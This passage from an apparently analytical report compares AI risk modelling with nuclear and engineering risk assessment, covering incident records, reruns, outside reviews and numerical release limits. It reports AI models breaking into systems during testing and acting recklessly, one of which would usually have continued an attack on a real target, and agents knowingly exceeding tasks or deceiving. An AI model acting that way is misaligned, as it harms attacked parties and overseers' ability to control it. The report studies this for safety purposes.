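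Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of that chance, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. These counts contradict the institute's summary, which says that most lowered it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### AI incidents as precursors

Nuclear analysts score a near miss by estimating the chance that it would have led to core damage. AI researchers have begun to collect incidents but not to score them this way. In a June progress report, METR (2026) sorts incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond its task and how deceptive it was. These categories don't measure how close an incident came to catastrophe.

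Records of causes can also go out of date quickly. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, but after closer study it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An analyst who used only the first explanation would have expected better network isolation to solve the problem.

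The incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic counts four incidents from seven test runs, because four of the runs attacked the same target. This resembles the choice between counting Fukushima as one accident or three. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, but many came from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

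Unlike reactor engineers, AI researchers can rerun an incident from any point. In one of the four cases, a model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that case, the model continued on most attempts, so it had been unlikely to stop. Researchers could use such reruns to estimate how often an incident would have gone further. But a rerun is a simulation, and they would still need to estimate whether other safeguards would have stopped the incident.

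A good database also needs people to report failures. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers highlight good results and leave out bad ones. They suggested that a neutral organisation collect reports, as NASA does for aviation. Pasman and Rogers blamed the same reluctance to report failures for the shortage of failure data in the chemical industry.

### Other proposed remedies

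Having several teams model the same case would probably expose mistakes. In the ammonia exercise, it revealed disagreements about facts as simple as the length of a pipe. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions give similar results, but this is reasonable only if the models' errors also differ. Five experts simulated by the same AI model, as in SaferAI's study, provide much weaker support than five people with separate experience. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when researchers use AI models to help estimate the risk from AI.

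The engineering record suggests that agreement on which defence works best may matter more than agreement on the amount of damage. The ammonia exercise supports this, since the teams agreed much more on which accidents were more likely than on how likely each one was. But all the teams could still omit the same scenario. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a remedy in which outside experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case.

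Outsiders need evidence to review an AI company's risk claims well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing. METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check.

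An explicit margin would allow for unknown dangers, but NASA's multiplier comes from the flight records of rockets. AI has no comparable record, so any multiplier for it would be a policy choice. The nuclear industry also uses safety rules that don't depend on probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how the industry combines PRA with conservative design and analysis of a limited set of assumed accidents. A similar rule for AI might require a hacking test to be safe even if the model ignores every instruction. The testers would then have to confirm that the network was isolated, whatever they had told the model.

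The quickest way to test the modellers themselves is to score their predictions. Suppose they give 90 percent ranges for 20 unrelated quantities that will be known within a year, such as ransom payments or success rates in a trial. If the ranges are well calibrated, about two should miss, and the chance of five or more misses is only 4 percent. If the ranges are so narrow that each has a 40 percent chance of missing, the chance of five or more misses is 95 percent, so 20 questions would be enough to expose severe overconfidence.

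The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people to say in advance how a result would change their view. For example, they said how much they would raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold gain. Answering in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but it does not test whether the revised estimate would be right.

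### Whether a number should decide a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but the framework attaches no probability to that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* sets out the case for a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths. A company that sets the limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that safety spending goes where it reduces harm most. A limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision; without one, a company can calculate a risk and then do nothing about it.

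The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. People also disagree about where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted frequency in different industries and countries ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A limit for AI raises the further question of whether to count only the risk that a new model adds. If each company treats its competitors' models as part of the background risk, all of them could release dangerous models while calculating that their own adds little.

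The paper concludes that numerical limits should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. It recommends using them mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, because abilities are easier to measure than risk. But these thresholds can also be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated two of its thresholds since its previous report.

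The engineering record supports both sides of the debate over numerical risk limits. Vale calculated that the risk of its Brumadinho dam failing was above the company's limit but left people in the path of a flood, so a limit does not guarantee action. Chubu Electric may have selected favourable earthquake simulations, as critics of numerical limits fear. On the other hand, the NRC could challenge Duke's failure rate for Jocassee Dam because Duke had published a number and the exclusions behind it, which were easier to dispute than a rating of "low" would have been.

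A numerical rule would also need to specify whether it applies to the most likely value or the mean. SaferAI's most likely value for yearly damage in the ransomware scenario with late 2025 AI is $103 million, but the mean is about $450 million. With a limit of $200 million, the AI would pass if the rule used the most likely value but fail if it used the mean. Safety goals for reactors use the mean, which would be the stricter choice here.

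If a risk model omits some ways to cause harm, adding them could only raise its estimate of the total risk. An estimate above the limit is therefore a stronger reason to stop a release than an estimate below the limit is to approve one. This doesn't hold if the model also omits defences, as SaferAI's does, because including them might bring the estimate below the limit. A regulator would need to know what the model omits before acting on either result.
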